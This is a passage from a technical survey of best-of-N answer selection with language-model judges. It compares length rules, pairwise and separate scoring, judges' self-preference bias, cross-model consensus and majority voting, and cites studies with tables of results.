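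Ordinary length differences can have a much smaller effect. In the five-response rankings described above, the longer response beat the shorter one 53.7% of the time, and some of that lead could be because the longer responses were better.

Samples from one model are often similar in style but still vary in length. One solution may take a short route while another includes abandoned ideas and a restart after an error. In the aspect-by-aspect tournament, the pools of eight samples varied enough in length for the selection rule to make a difference. Adding a heavily weighted vote for brevity shortened the chosen solutions by 13–16% on one mathematics contest and 8–14% on another, and reduced the number of correct answers by at most three in any setting.

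### Choosing by length alone

A selector that uses only length is a useful check on a judge. If the judge does no better, reading the solutions may have added little.

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, picked the sample with the shortest reasoning from pools of 32. The samples came from versions of Qwen3-0.6B trained on Countdown, where the goal is to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The results cover only mixed problems.

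| Selector | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 56.1% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Shortest reasoning | 86.9% | 69.9% |

On Countdown, the shortest-reasoning rule recovered about 70% of the headroom and voting 44%. On GSM8K, the rule recovered only 17% and voting 32%.

The difference makes sense because Countdown is a search. A model that finds a working expression can check it in one line and stop, while one that hasn't found it keeps trying, so long reasoning is a sign that the search is going badly. In a school mathematics problem, a short solution may have skipped a step. Korman also limited reasoning to 600 tokens during training, and if the same limit applied in this test, some of the long Countdown failures may have reached it before finding an answer.

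Choosing the longest response did not improve scores in one study, even on open-ended tasks, where longer answers might be expected to look better. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested a rule that returns the longest of up to 64 responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini graded the text answers out of 10. The rule and a single sample both scored 7.69 on open-ended requests, 6.26 on factual questions with long answers and 64% on mathematics.

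The exact match probably comes from how the scores were reported. The paper's main results give each method's best score over several pool sizes, including a pool of one, where the longest sample is the only sample. If these scores were reported the same way, choosing the longest of several responses never helped and may have hurt. The match also gives no evidence that GPT-4o-mini rewarded length among this model's answers. But nearly all the open-ended samples had much the same content, so any selector had little to gain.

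Length is informative when it reflects something that happened during the attempt, such as a failed search. A longer solution can also be better because it covers a case that the others leave out, as did the tournament solution that considered negative logarithms. Lengths have to be compared between samples for the same question, since a hard question makes both correct and incorrect solutions longer. The simplest way to find out whether shorter or longer solutions are better is to run both length rules on some solved problems. On Countdown, a verifier that Korman trained beat the length rule by 6 to 13 points at every sampling budget, so it had learned more than length.

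### "The Comparative Trap"

The best-known case against comparison is an experiment in *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024). It used two sets of response pairs with human preferences. MT-Bench supplied 1,131 judgements of ordinary chatbot answers, and LLMBar-Adversarial supplied 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks polished but departs from it. Each judge either scored the two responses separately or compared them. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

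| Judge | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, compared | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing responses did worse than scoring each one alone on the adversarial pairs, but better on the ordinary ones. The proposed explanation is that a judge looking at two responses focuses on obvious differences, such as fluency. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but still chose it.

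One remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response separately and then compare the two with both analyses in the prompt. This raised GPT-3.5-turbo to 54.2% on the adversarial set and GPT-4o-mini to 78.1%, about the same as separate scoring. Because the analyses can be reused, PREPAIR adds only one call per sample, so a tournament with 16 samples and 48 comparisons would take 64 calls.

The reversal between the two sets is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scoring method also changed. The pointwise judge used the mean grade on the adversarial set but a single whole-number grade, which produces more ties, on MT-Bench. That could explain why GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini on MT-Bench. The gap on the adversarial set also shrinks from 16 points with GPT-3.5-turbo to 2 points with GPT-4o, or about six of the 319 pairs.

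Newer tests have given mixed results. In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues found the same weakness with wordiness, flattery and an assertive tone. Overall, these changes reversed about 35% of comparisons and 9% of separate judgements. Separate judgements may be more stable partly because the grading is coarse. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, their separate scores tied 85–93% of the time, and a judge that gives nearly everything the same grade is hard to sway. But coarse grading can't explain all of the difference, because when one response broke one or two of its three formatting instructions and sounded more assertive, comparison became much less accurate and separate scoring barely changed.

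In a 2026 study using GPT-5 and ordinary chatbot answers, Landesberg found that comparing answers worked much better than scoring each one alone. For choices between two answers, separate scoring recovered 21.1% of the possible gain over a random pick, while comparison recovered 61.2%. Some of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised these percentages.

### When one model wrote every sample

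In these tests, someone chose or rewrote a response to make it look better than it was. When a model answers the same question 16 times, its samples tend to share a tone, vocabulary and layout, and the features they share give none of them an advantage. The remaining differences, such as length, confidence and detail, may have little to do with correctness, but nobody has arranged for them to favour the wrong sample.

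In one experiment with the aspect-by-aspect tournament, the same small model wrote eight solutions and judged them, either by comparing them or by approving each one separately. Comparison did better for both models tested on all five tasks, though it used more calls. On 93 Harvard–MIT contest problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 36 by comparison and 30 by separate approval, and GPT-5-mini solved 33 and 27.

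The trap probably doesn't disappear completely. With 128 samples, one wrong solution may sound unusually confident and thorough, and it will be compared with the correct ones late in the tournament, when the choices are close. The elaborate software patch that won its comparison despite introducing new errors may be an example. Using PREPAIR or grading each finalist separately would be a reasonable safeguard at that stage, though neither has been tested on a pool of this kind in published work.

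## Self-preference when every candidate is the model's own

When a language model judges its own answer against another model's, it often picks its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognize text it had written, and that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more. This bias is a serious problem when models compete, as on a leaderboard. But in best-of-N, one model normally writes every sample, so a preference for its own text doesn't obviously favour any one of them.

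### How much do judges favour themselves?

A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out by using pairs of similar quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 requests, and two other models graded every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average grades differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

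LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time. When it compared two answers from other models, it picked a given one in both orders 43.4% of the time. Its measured self-preference is the difference, 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, at −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral.

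The baseline that Yang and colleagues subtract can't remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, as it is meant to. Their definition counts every pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A model that writes long answers and prefers them would therefore seem to favour itself even if it could not identify its own answers.

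They also tested a remedy on four of the models that favoured themselves. The judge separately chose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer with the most choices won. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much less for the other three. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

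Some apparent self-preference probably comes from the difficulty of the questions. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes choose its own wrong answer even if it doesn't favour its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) estimates this effect using stand-in models of matched ability. Correcting for it reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.76% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

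### What cancels within one model's pool

Suppose a judge's grade for sample $i$ is

$$g_i=q_i+s+\lambda t_i+m_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the sample's real quality, $s$ is a bonus for the judge's own work, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The number $t_i$ measures how typical the sample is of the model's writing, and $\lambda$ is how much the judge likes typical writing. The term $m_i$ is any credit the judge gives because it shares a mistake with the sample. (In the earlier additive model of grading, $\lambda t_i$ and $m_i$ were both part of the sample-specific error.) For two samples from the same model, the expected difference is

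$$(q_i-q_j)+\lambda(t_i-t_j)+(m_i-m_j).$$

The bonus $s$ cancels, as the judge's overall generosity did in the earlier model. It still does harm if it pushes several samples to the top of the scale, or if a system compares the grade with a fixed threshold. Under Reflexion, for example, the small model that approved all its own answers never made a second attempt.

However, the bonus may not be equal for every sample. Kadavath and colleagues remarked that a model has no explicit sign that particular tokens were its own. Its earlier answers appear in a new prompt as ordinary text, so it can only infer from the content who wrote them. If it recognizes some samples as its own more easily than others, those samples could get a larger bonus, which would have much the same effect as a preference for typical writing.

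The invented pool of eight answers shows how such a preference could change the winner. Mean log-probability per token is a rough measure of how typical a sample is. It is −0.34 for y1, which is correct, and −0.25 for y2, which is wrong. If the judge adds 20 points per unit of mean log-probability, y2 gains 1.8 points on y1, so it would win even if y1 deserved a grade one point higher.

The four samples with the common wrong answer have an average log-probability of −0.28 and the three correct ones average −0.31, so a preference for more probable text would favour the wrong answer. That preference could help in other pools. Chen and colleagues did better than random selection when they chose programs by log-probability alone.

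### Three causes that look alike

A judge that overrates its own wrong answer may be lenient toward its own work, may score familiar wording higher, or may be repeating the mistake it made when writing the answer. Testing each explanation would probably take a different experiment.

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency toward its own work | The claim about who wrote the solution | Every word of the solution | The grade rises when the judge believes the solution is its own |
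| A taste for familiar wording | The wording, using another model to rewrite it | Every step, including the errors | The grade falls after the rewrite |
| Repeating the same mistake | The judge, using an equally able one from another family | The rewritten solution and the prompt | The new judge catches errors that the original judge misses |

The last experiment needs the rewritten solution because changing the judge also changes which wording is familiar.

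*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how claims of authorship affect grading when the material contains none of the models' own wording. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same models then graded all the sets on a 7-point scale.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher grades on average, partly because some had chosen well. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the other sets, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges whose grades barely varied, the judges' average preference for their own sets fell to 0.003 points. Individual judges still differed considerably, so this average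 does not mean that each one was neutral.

The same set scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model." All ten judges shifted in this direction, and it made no difference who had really chosen the set. An earlier study, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), used the names of real models. The label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whoever had written the text. Chae and colleagues avoided model names because a name conveys a model's reputation as well as authorship.

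*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that stating who wrote a piece of code had little effect. Ratings of insecure code typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because 0.43 points is about 7% of a 7-point scale's range and half a point is 5% of a 10-point range.

The position of the code in the conversation mattered more. When GPT-5 saw its own software patches in a new prompt, it rated the working patch above the failing one in 99% of pairs. When the patches appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation, this fell to 92%, mainly because it gave failing patches higher ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 99% when it judged the same GPT-5 patches in the same position.

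This kind of leniency does not cancel out across candidates, because it helps wrong answers more than correct ones. The simplest precaution is to put the samples in a new prompt, as selection methods such as V1-Infer and SCORPIO do.

Khullar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri that traced self-preference to familiarity, since judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a response affects how strongly a judge favours its own responses.

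Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as a major cause, because each model's sets had a recognizable pattern and the judges still showed no overall preference for their own sets. But every set used the same prewritten sentences, so this is weak evidence about the effect of wording. None of these studies reworded a model's own samples and had the model choose among them again, which would be the most relevant test for best-of-N.

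Lu and colleagues found, across 12 models, that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. They calculated this relationship only for models judging other models. In their wider tests, models gained least from judging themselves and most from a judge in another model family.

These results don't distinguish a preference for familiar solutions from shared mistakes, since similar solutions may involve both. Ability may also matter. A strong model's mistakes tend to be on hard problems, while the other families it judges include weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to catch.

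A judge can repeat a mistake without favouring any answer. Suppose it checks each sample by solving the problem again and comparing the final answers. In the invented pool, the model reaches 18 in 50% of attempts and 12 in 37.5%, so over many checks the judge would accept each sample with either answer at about that answer's rate. This reproduces the majority vote but takes much more compute. A real judge can do better if it reads the solution and finds the faulty step, but the more it relies on solving the problem again, the more its errors will match the writer's.

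### Changing the judge but not the samples

Buvanesh and colleagues had different judges grade the same pool of samples from Qwen3.5-4B. Each judge graded the samples in random groups of four for 20 rounds.

| Judge | Ranking error, HMMT | Accuracy, HMMT | Ranking error, LiveCodeBench v6 | Accuracy, LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (the writer) | 0.17 | 67.6% | 0.23 | 57.0% |
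| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.07 | 75.0% | 0.13 | 71.6% |

The gain in accuracy is about two problems out of 30 on the mathematics contest and 19 out of 131 on the programming benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B is more capable than the writer and comes from a different family, so we can't tell from this result which difference mattered. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the writer's own family, also reduced systematic error and chose better answers on both benchmarks, so greater ability can help even when the judge is closely related to the writer. Coming from a different family could also help, but measuring that benefit would require two equally able judges, one from each family.

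Gemma-4-E4B comes closer to that test. On the programming problems, its squared bias was 0.17, almost the same as the 0.18 of Qwen, the writer, yet the two judges disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. In 7.7% of pairs only Gemma put the correct program first, and in 6.2% only Qwen did. Buvanesh and colleagues conclude that models with similar systematic error can be wrong about different pairs.

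The 13.9% is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because two runs of the same judge also disagree on some pairs. The writer's ranking error was 0.23 and its squared bias was 0.18, which leaves a variance of about 0.05. For a pair misranked with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance. Two runs of Qwen3.5-4B would therefore disagree on about 10% of pairs (8% to 12%, allowing for rounding).

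If the two judges' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 35% of pairs. Some pairs are hard for any judge, so the real figure should be lower. Still, the observed 13.9% is much closer to the disagreement between two runs of the same judge than to 35%. Gemma was right in about a third of the cases where Qwen was wrong, and part of that third is noise. Independence seems to explain a modest share of the disagreement, and ability more likely explains most of GPT-OSS-20B's gain.

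### When models from different families agree

Another way to look for shared mistakes is to have other models solve the problem without seeing the samples. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 samples per problem. Qwen and three models from other families (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, and the sample whose answer matched the most of these solutions was selected. Liu compared this method, called cross-model consensus, with voting among the 12 samples and with having Qwen grade each sample once.

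| Benchmark | Problems | Vote among the samples | Qwen's own grades | Cross-model consensus | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The poor results for Qwen's grades are not enough to support Liu's claim that a model cannot judge its own samples, because Qwen graded each sample alone and only once, the weakest form of self-verification. The other models may also have been better at the problems. On AIME 2024, a plain vote among the four models' own solutions was right 70.0% of the time, and removing Qwen raised this to about 77%.

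In a further experiment, Liu controlled for ability by comparing panels of two to four different models with panels that sampled one model the same number of times, averaged over the same four models. Using different models improved accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but changed it by only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The clearest evidence that independence helps at equal ability therefore comes from AIME 2024, a single contest with 30 problems.

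Liu also measured the correlation between solvers' failures, where 1 means that two solvers fail on exactly the same problems and 0 means that their failures are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and still 0.47 for models from different families. Each figure partly reflects that some problems are harder for all models, and two models can fail on the same problem with different wrong answers.

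When all the models give the same wrong answer, agreement can't reveal the mistake. This never happened on the 60 AIME problems, but the four models agreed on an answer marked wrong for six of the 198 GPQA questions. Two of those were grading errors. In one of the other four, all the models counted the revolutions of a particle in an accelerator the same way and got 2,500, when the correct answer was 3,536. A judge from another family would probably have approved the wrong answer too.

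### Does comparing samples reduce self-preference?

Comparing two samples mostly hides the judge's leniency, because a bonus that both receive doesn't show up in the verdict. Leniency matters again when the system has to decide whether the winner is good enough to return. If both samples are wrong, a lenient judge may still give the better one a high grade.

A judge's preference for familiar wording could be stronger when it compares samples than when it scores each one alone, because it sees the more typical sample next to a less typical one. Tripathi and colleagues found that wordy rewriting affected comparisons more than separate grades, but that doesn't show that familiar wording would too.

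Comparison can reduce shared mistakes if at least one sample in the prompt avoids them, as in the tournament problem. In the cross-judge experiment, Qwen3.5-4B graded its samples in groups of four, but its ranking error on the mathematics contest was still ten percentage points higher than GPT-OSS-20B's. Comparison therefore left at least ten points of error that another judge could correct, though much of it was probably due to a lack of ability rather than self-preference.

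## When ranking beats counting votes

Majority voting takes no extra compute once the samples exist, so having a model rank its own samples, by scores or by comparisons, is only worthwhile if it beats the vote. It did in some tests, but in others the model's judging turned more correct answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

### What a majority vote already knows

A vote estimates which final answer the model gives most often. The estimate is noisy with few samples and settles on the most common answer as the number of samples grows, whether or not that answer is right. The table shows the chance that the vote is correct when the model gives only two different answers to a question.

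| Share of samples that are correct | One sample | Vote of 9 | Vote of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 73% | 95% |
| 40% | 40% | 27% | 5% |

The correct answer can win with less than half the votes. If 20% of samples are correct and the rest scatter over dozens of mistakes, a vote over many samples will pick the correct answer. Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one, and more samples then make the failure more certain. On a 15-question competition exam, Zhao and colleagues found that a vote over 10,000 samples was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

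Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes a correct answer less likely. Two small open models answered 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 samples per question. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions.

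Those percentages make voting sound more harmful than it was. A question counts as hurt by voting even if the model got it right only 3% of the time and the vote lowered that to zero. The figures therefore mostly show how often the right answer is in the pool but a wrong one is more common. These are the questions where a judge could help, though Bahuguna did not test one.

On these questions, the size of the majority didn't show which votes to trust. Where agreement was highest, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% of the time for Llama. Llama was more accurate when its samples agreed less.

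### Fixes and breaks

When a judge picks a different answer from the vote, it can fix a wrong answer, break a right one, or swap one wrong answer for another. The swaps change nothing. If the judge fixes $F$ answers and breaks $B$ out of $Q$ questions, then

$$\text{accuracy with the judge}=\text{accuracy of the vote}+\frac{F-B}{Q}.$$

Letting a judge overrule the vote therefore pays only if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Suppose the vote is right on a share $v$ of the questions, and the judge breaks a share $b$ of those and fixes a share $f$ of the others. The condition becomes

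$$f(1-v)>bv,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{f}{b}>\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 questions and a judge that fixes 30% of wrong votes and breaks 10% of right ones.

| Questions the vote gets right | Fixed | Broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 50 | +100 |
| 750 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 900 | 30 | 90 | −60 |

The same judge helps where voting is often wrong and hurts where it is usually right. A 30% fix rate may be harder to reach than it looks, because a judge can fix a wrong vote only if the pool contains a correct sample. If a third of the wrong votes have one, the judge has to find it in 90% of those cases to reach 30%.

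A model is also at a disadvantage when it judges its own work. When the vote picks a wrong answer, the model has given that answer in more samples than the right one, so it may well find the wrong answer convincing when it judges. The model can probably catch its occasional errors more easily, but voting usually removes those already.

### One correct answer in 200

Problem 11 on the second 2024 AIME exam is about triples of nonnegative integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that add up to 300 and satisfy

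$$ab(a+b)+bc(b+c)+ca(c+a)=6{,}000{,}000.$$

The task is to count them. The left-hand side equals $(a+b+c)(ab+bc+ca)-3abc$, so putting in the sum of 300 and dividing by 3 gives

$$100(ab+bc+ca)-abc=2{,}000{,}000.$$

It follows that

$$(100-a)(100-b)(100-c)=1{,}000{,}000-3{,}000{,}000+2{,}000{,}000=0,$$

and at least one of the three numbers must be 100. If $a=100$, then $b$ can be anything from 0 to 200, which gives 201 triples. The same holds for $b$ and $c$, for a total of 603. This counts the triple $(100,100,100)$ three times, so the answer is 601.

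On the exam question from earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the correct answer, 601, in only one of 200 samples. The most common answer, in 124 samples, was 1, which a solver gets by finding $(100,100,100)$ and stopping there. Another 21 samples gave 7, which a solver gets by also counting the six orderings of 0, 100 and 200. Voting would return 601 only if the model gave that answer more often than any other.

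Scoring each sample alone still found the correct one, giving it 98% and the samples that answered 1 at most 36%. This may be because rejecting these answers is much easier than solving the problem. Without spotting the factorisation, a judge can refute an answer of 1 by finding one other triple that works, such as $(0,100,200)$, for which the left-hand side is $100\times200\times300=6{,}000{,}000$.

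The success also depended on an unusually large pool. If the model is right once in 200 attempts, a pool of 16 samples contains a correct one only about 8% of the time.

In the totals given earlier, the full procedure, which also compares close finalists, beat a vote over the same 200 samples on all four test sets. Voting over 1,000 samples instead of 200 changed the vote's totals by at most two questions in either direction, so drawing more samples would not have given the vote the same gains.

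The size of the gains fits the rule. On MATH, the vote got 40 questions wrong, which the procedure could correct, and 460 right, which it could make wrong. The procedure gained only 7 questions there. On LiveBench Reasoning, the vote got 65 wrong and 75 right, and the procedure gained 22.

### GenSelect against a larger vote

GenSelect, which shows the judge up to 16 solutions at once, also beat voting. Toshniwal and colleagues drew 64 solutions from QwQ-32B for each of 256 competition problems and had the same model choose among them.

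| How QwQ-32B's answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vote over 64 samples | 68.4% |
| Scoring each sample alone | 69.1% |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% |
| GenSelect, vote over the winners of eight runs | 73.4% |
| Perfect chooser | 85.2% |

Voting solved 175 problems and missed another 43 for which the pool held a correct sample. Eight runs of GenSelect gained a net 13 problems, a little under a third of the 43 that could have been gained. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, a stronger model, 32 runs raised accuracy from 84.0% to 87.1%, or about eight problems. The gains came mainly from the Harvard–MIT contest problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, QwQ solved one fewer with GenSelect than with voting.

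A fairer comparison gives the vote the extra compute that judging would have used. Toshniwal and colleagues compared a vote over $2N$ samples with $N$ samples followed by $N$ runs of GenSelect.

| Total runs of the model | DeepSeek-R1, all samples | DeepSeek-R1, half judging | QwQ-32B, all samples | QwQ-32B, half judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.8% | 82.4% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 16 | 84.4% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
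| 32 | 84.4% | 87.1% | 68.0% | 71.9% |

Voting over DeepSeek's answers did no better with 32 samples than with 16, so the runs used for judging would have added little as extra samples. With a total of eight runs, drawing more samples still worked slightly better than judging. The comparison counts every run as the same amount of compute, which favours GenSelect somewhat, because a judge also has to read the solutions and another model had to summarise them.

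### When correct samples are in the minority

Overall accuracy can hide large gains and losses that cancel out. Korman split the results by whether correct samples made up a minority or a majority of each pool of 32. For the verifier, Korman separately trained a copy of the small writer model to tell correct samples from incorrect ones, which gave it an advantage over a model that judges its own work without such training.

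| Problems | Number | Random sample | Majority vote | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct samples in the minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, correct samples in the majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, correct samples in the majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the verifier solved about 27 more minority problems than voting did, and about 23 fewer majority problems. These effects nearly cancel, so overall accuracy was almost the same, at 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for voting. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the verifier solved about 750 more minority problems than voting did, and no fewer of the rest.

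Nobody knows in advance whether correct samples will be in the minority on a problem, so a user cannot get ranking's gains on those problems without its losses on the others. Voting can still succeed when correct samples are in the minority, because if the wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer can be the most common one. On Countdown, voting on such problems was right twice as often as a random pick, although Korman writes that it is no better than a random pick by construction.

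### The same eight samples, counted and judged

The clearest evidence for counting votes comes from Mirzaei, who had three sizes of Qwen2.5 each pick the best of eight samples, then took a vote over the same eight. Each test set had 150 questions. The numbers of fixes and breaks below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Test set | Model picks | Vote | Picks that differ from the vote | Fixed | Broken |
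|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 | 2 | 14 |
| 3B | GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 | 2 | 19 |
| 3B | MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 | 1 | 27 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 | 2 | 4 |

Voting was ahead by 8.0 and 11.3 points with the smallest model and by 2.0 and 1.3 points with the largest, where the difference could be chance. On MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, the penalty for judging grew to 17.3 points with the 3B model before it fell, although Mirzaei describes the penalty as shrinking steadily with size.

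Mirzaei argues that the gap closes because larger models agree with the vote more often, not because they win more of the disagreements. The table clearly shows the increased agreement, but the claim about disagreements is uncertain because only five on GSM8K and six on MATH-500 affected the 7B model's score. On the 109 MATH-500 questions for which every method in the study gave a readable answer, the 7B model's picks were 2.7 points ahead of a vote that used the same number of generated tokens, which hints that the claim may be wrong. That subset leaves out questions whose solutions ran too long, so it is easier than the full set.

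The judge in this experiment had about the weakest prompt possible. It saw all eight solutions together and could reply only with the number of the best one, so it could not work through the differences before deciding. The GenSelect models were larger, had training in long reasoning, and wrote out an analysis first. Any of these differences could explain why GenSelect beat the vote and Mirzaei's models did not. The experiment is a good reason not to ask a small model for a quick pick when votes are available, but it is much weaker evidence about careful comparison by a strong model.

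### Overruling correct plans

A more capable judge with a better prompt can also choose worse answers than the vote. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B plan responses to disasters. For each plan, the models had to choose from 26 tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, and specify how each step's output feeds into the next. The format is strict enough for a program to match identical plans and count votes.

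One task was to sharpen a satellite image, then use the sharpened image to mark objects and, separately, landslides. Of 32 plans from GPT-4o-mini, 25 gave the landslide step the object map instead of the image, and only seven were correct. With a different prompt, 29 of 32 plans from the same model were correct. The answer that wins a vote depends on the prompt as well as the model, so rewording the prompt may sometimes improve the result more than adding a judge.

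GPT-4o then judged the most common plans for each task, up to three at a time, with access to the full tool specifications. Other models had written the plans, so this was not self-verification. The researchers had merged identical plans and did not show GPT-4o how many votes each had.

Across nine pools of 183 tasks each, the vote was right in 1,141 of 1,647 cases. The judge corrected 90 wrong votes but replaced 175 right ones with wrong answers, which lowered the number of correct answers to 1,056.

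When the vote was wrong and a correct plan was among the top three, the judge found it half the time (90 of 181 cases), compared with 36.5% for a random pick. But the judge also overturned 27% of the 638 correct votes where it had an alternative to choose. To gain as many correct answers as it lost, it could have overturned only 14% of them. The judge's preference for elaborate plans may have contributed, since 53% of the plans it wrongly chose had more steps than the correct plans they replaced, compared with 28% in its successful corrections.

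Letting the judge decide only close votes did not produce a gain that carried over to other runs. The judge did most of its damage when the leading plan was ahead by at least half of all the votes, fixing 18 answers and breaking 98. Limiting it to leads of at most 15% of the votes produced 31 fixes and 27 breaks, but the researchers chose that limit by trying several on the test data. When they set the limit on some runs and applied it to others, the judge fixed 38 answers and broke 39.

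### Tests with a different baseline

Two studies cast doubt on self-judging, but they are not evidence in favour of counting votes. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models choose among eight of their own answers to each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer among its eight for 54.7% of the problems and chose one for 41.9%, so it missed 11 of the 47 it could have got right.

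Jain puts the share of headroom recovered at 36%. This implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time and that the model's own choice was about seven points better than a random pick. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting also failed to close the gap, because the answers to these problems varied so much. The study therefore shows that self-judging falls well short of a perfect chooser, but it doesn't show that counting votes works better.

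According to Jain, the gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often it chooses one grows with the model's ability, but the evidence comes from two models. Using an outside judge also had a small effect in absolute terms. A stronger model from another family chose correctly on three more problems than the model that wrote the answers, and a weaker one on two fewer.

In the older study, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*) asked whether models are better at choosing among their own answers than at answering in the first place. For each question, they compared the answer a model chose with one picked at random from the same pool. They tested 14 models, including several Llama models and GPT-4-turbo, on school mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and general requests. The differences were mostly tiny. On mathematics, the chosen answer was on average 0.8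 points less accurate than the random one, although the strongest models' choices were slightly more accurate than random ones.

Their null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it, is that models are *not* better at choosing. A p-value below 0.05 would reject it. By their count, 54 of 56 tests failed to do so. (The true number of tests seems to be 55, since they left out one combination of model and task.) They treat this as support for the hypothesis, but failing to reject a claim is not evidence that it is true. The tests could easily have missed modest benefits, since even Llama-2-70B's gain of 2.2 points from choosing on 1,319 mathematics questions did not count as significant.

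The paper also gets the direction of the p-values wrong in two places. The caption of the main results table lists 54 of them as *below* 0.05, and one sentence describes the p-values of the two rejections as high enough. The numbers in the table are consistent with the correct reading.

On questions with a fixed answer, a random pick is easier to beat than a vote, so models that could not beat a random pick would have been unlikely to beat a vote. The experiments in the earlier sections show that later models usually beat a random pick.

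### Votes weighted by scores

Counting and judging can be combined. In a weighted vote, each sample contributes its score instead of a single vote, so an answer $a$ receives

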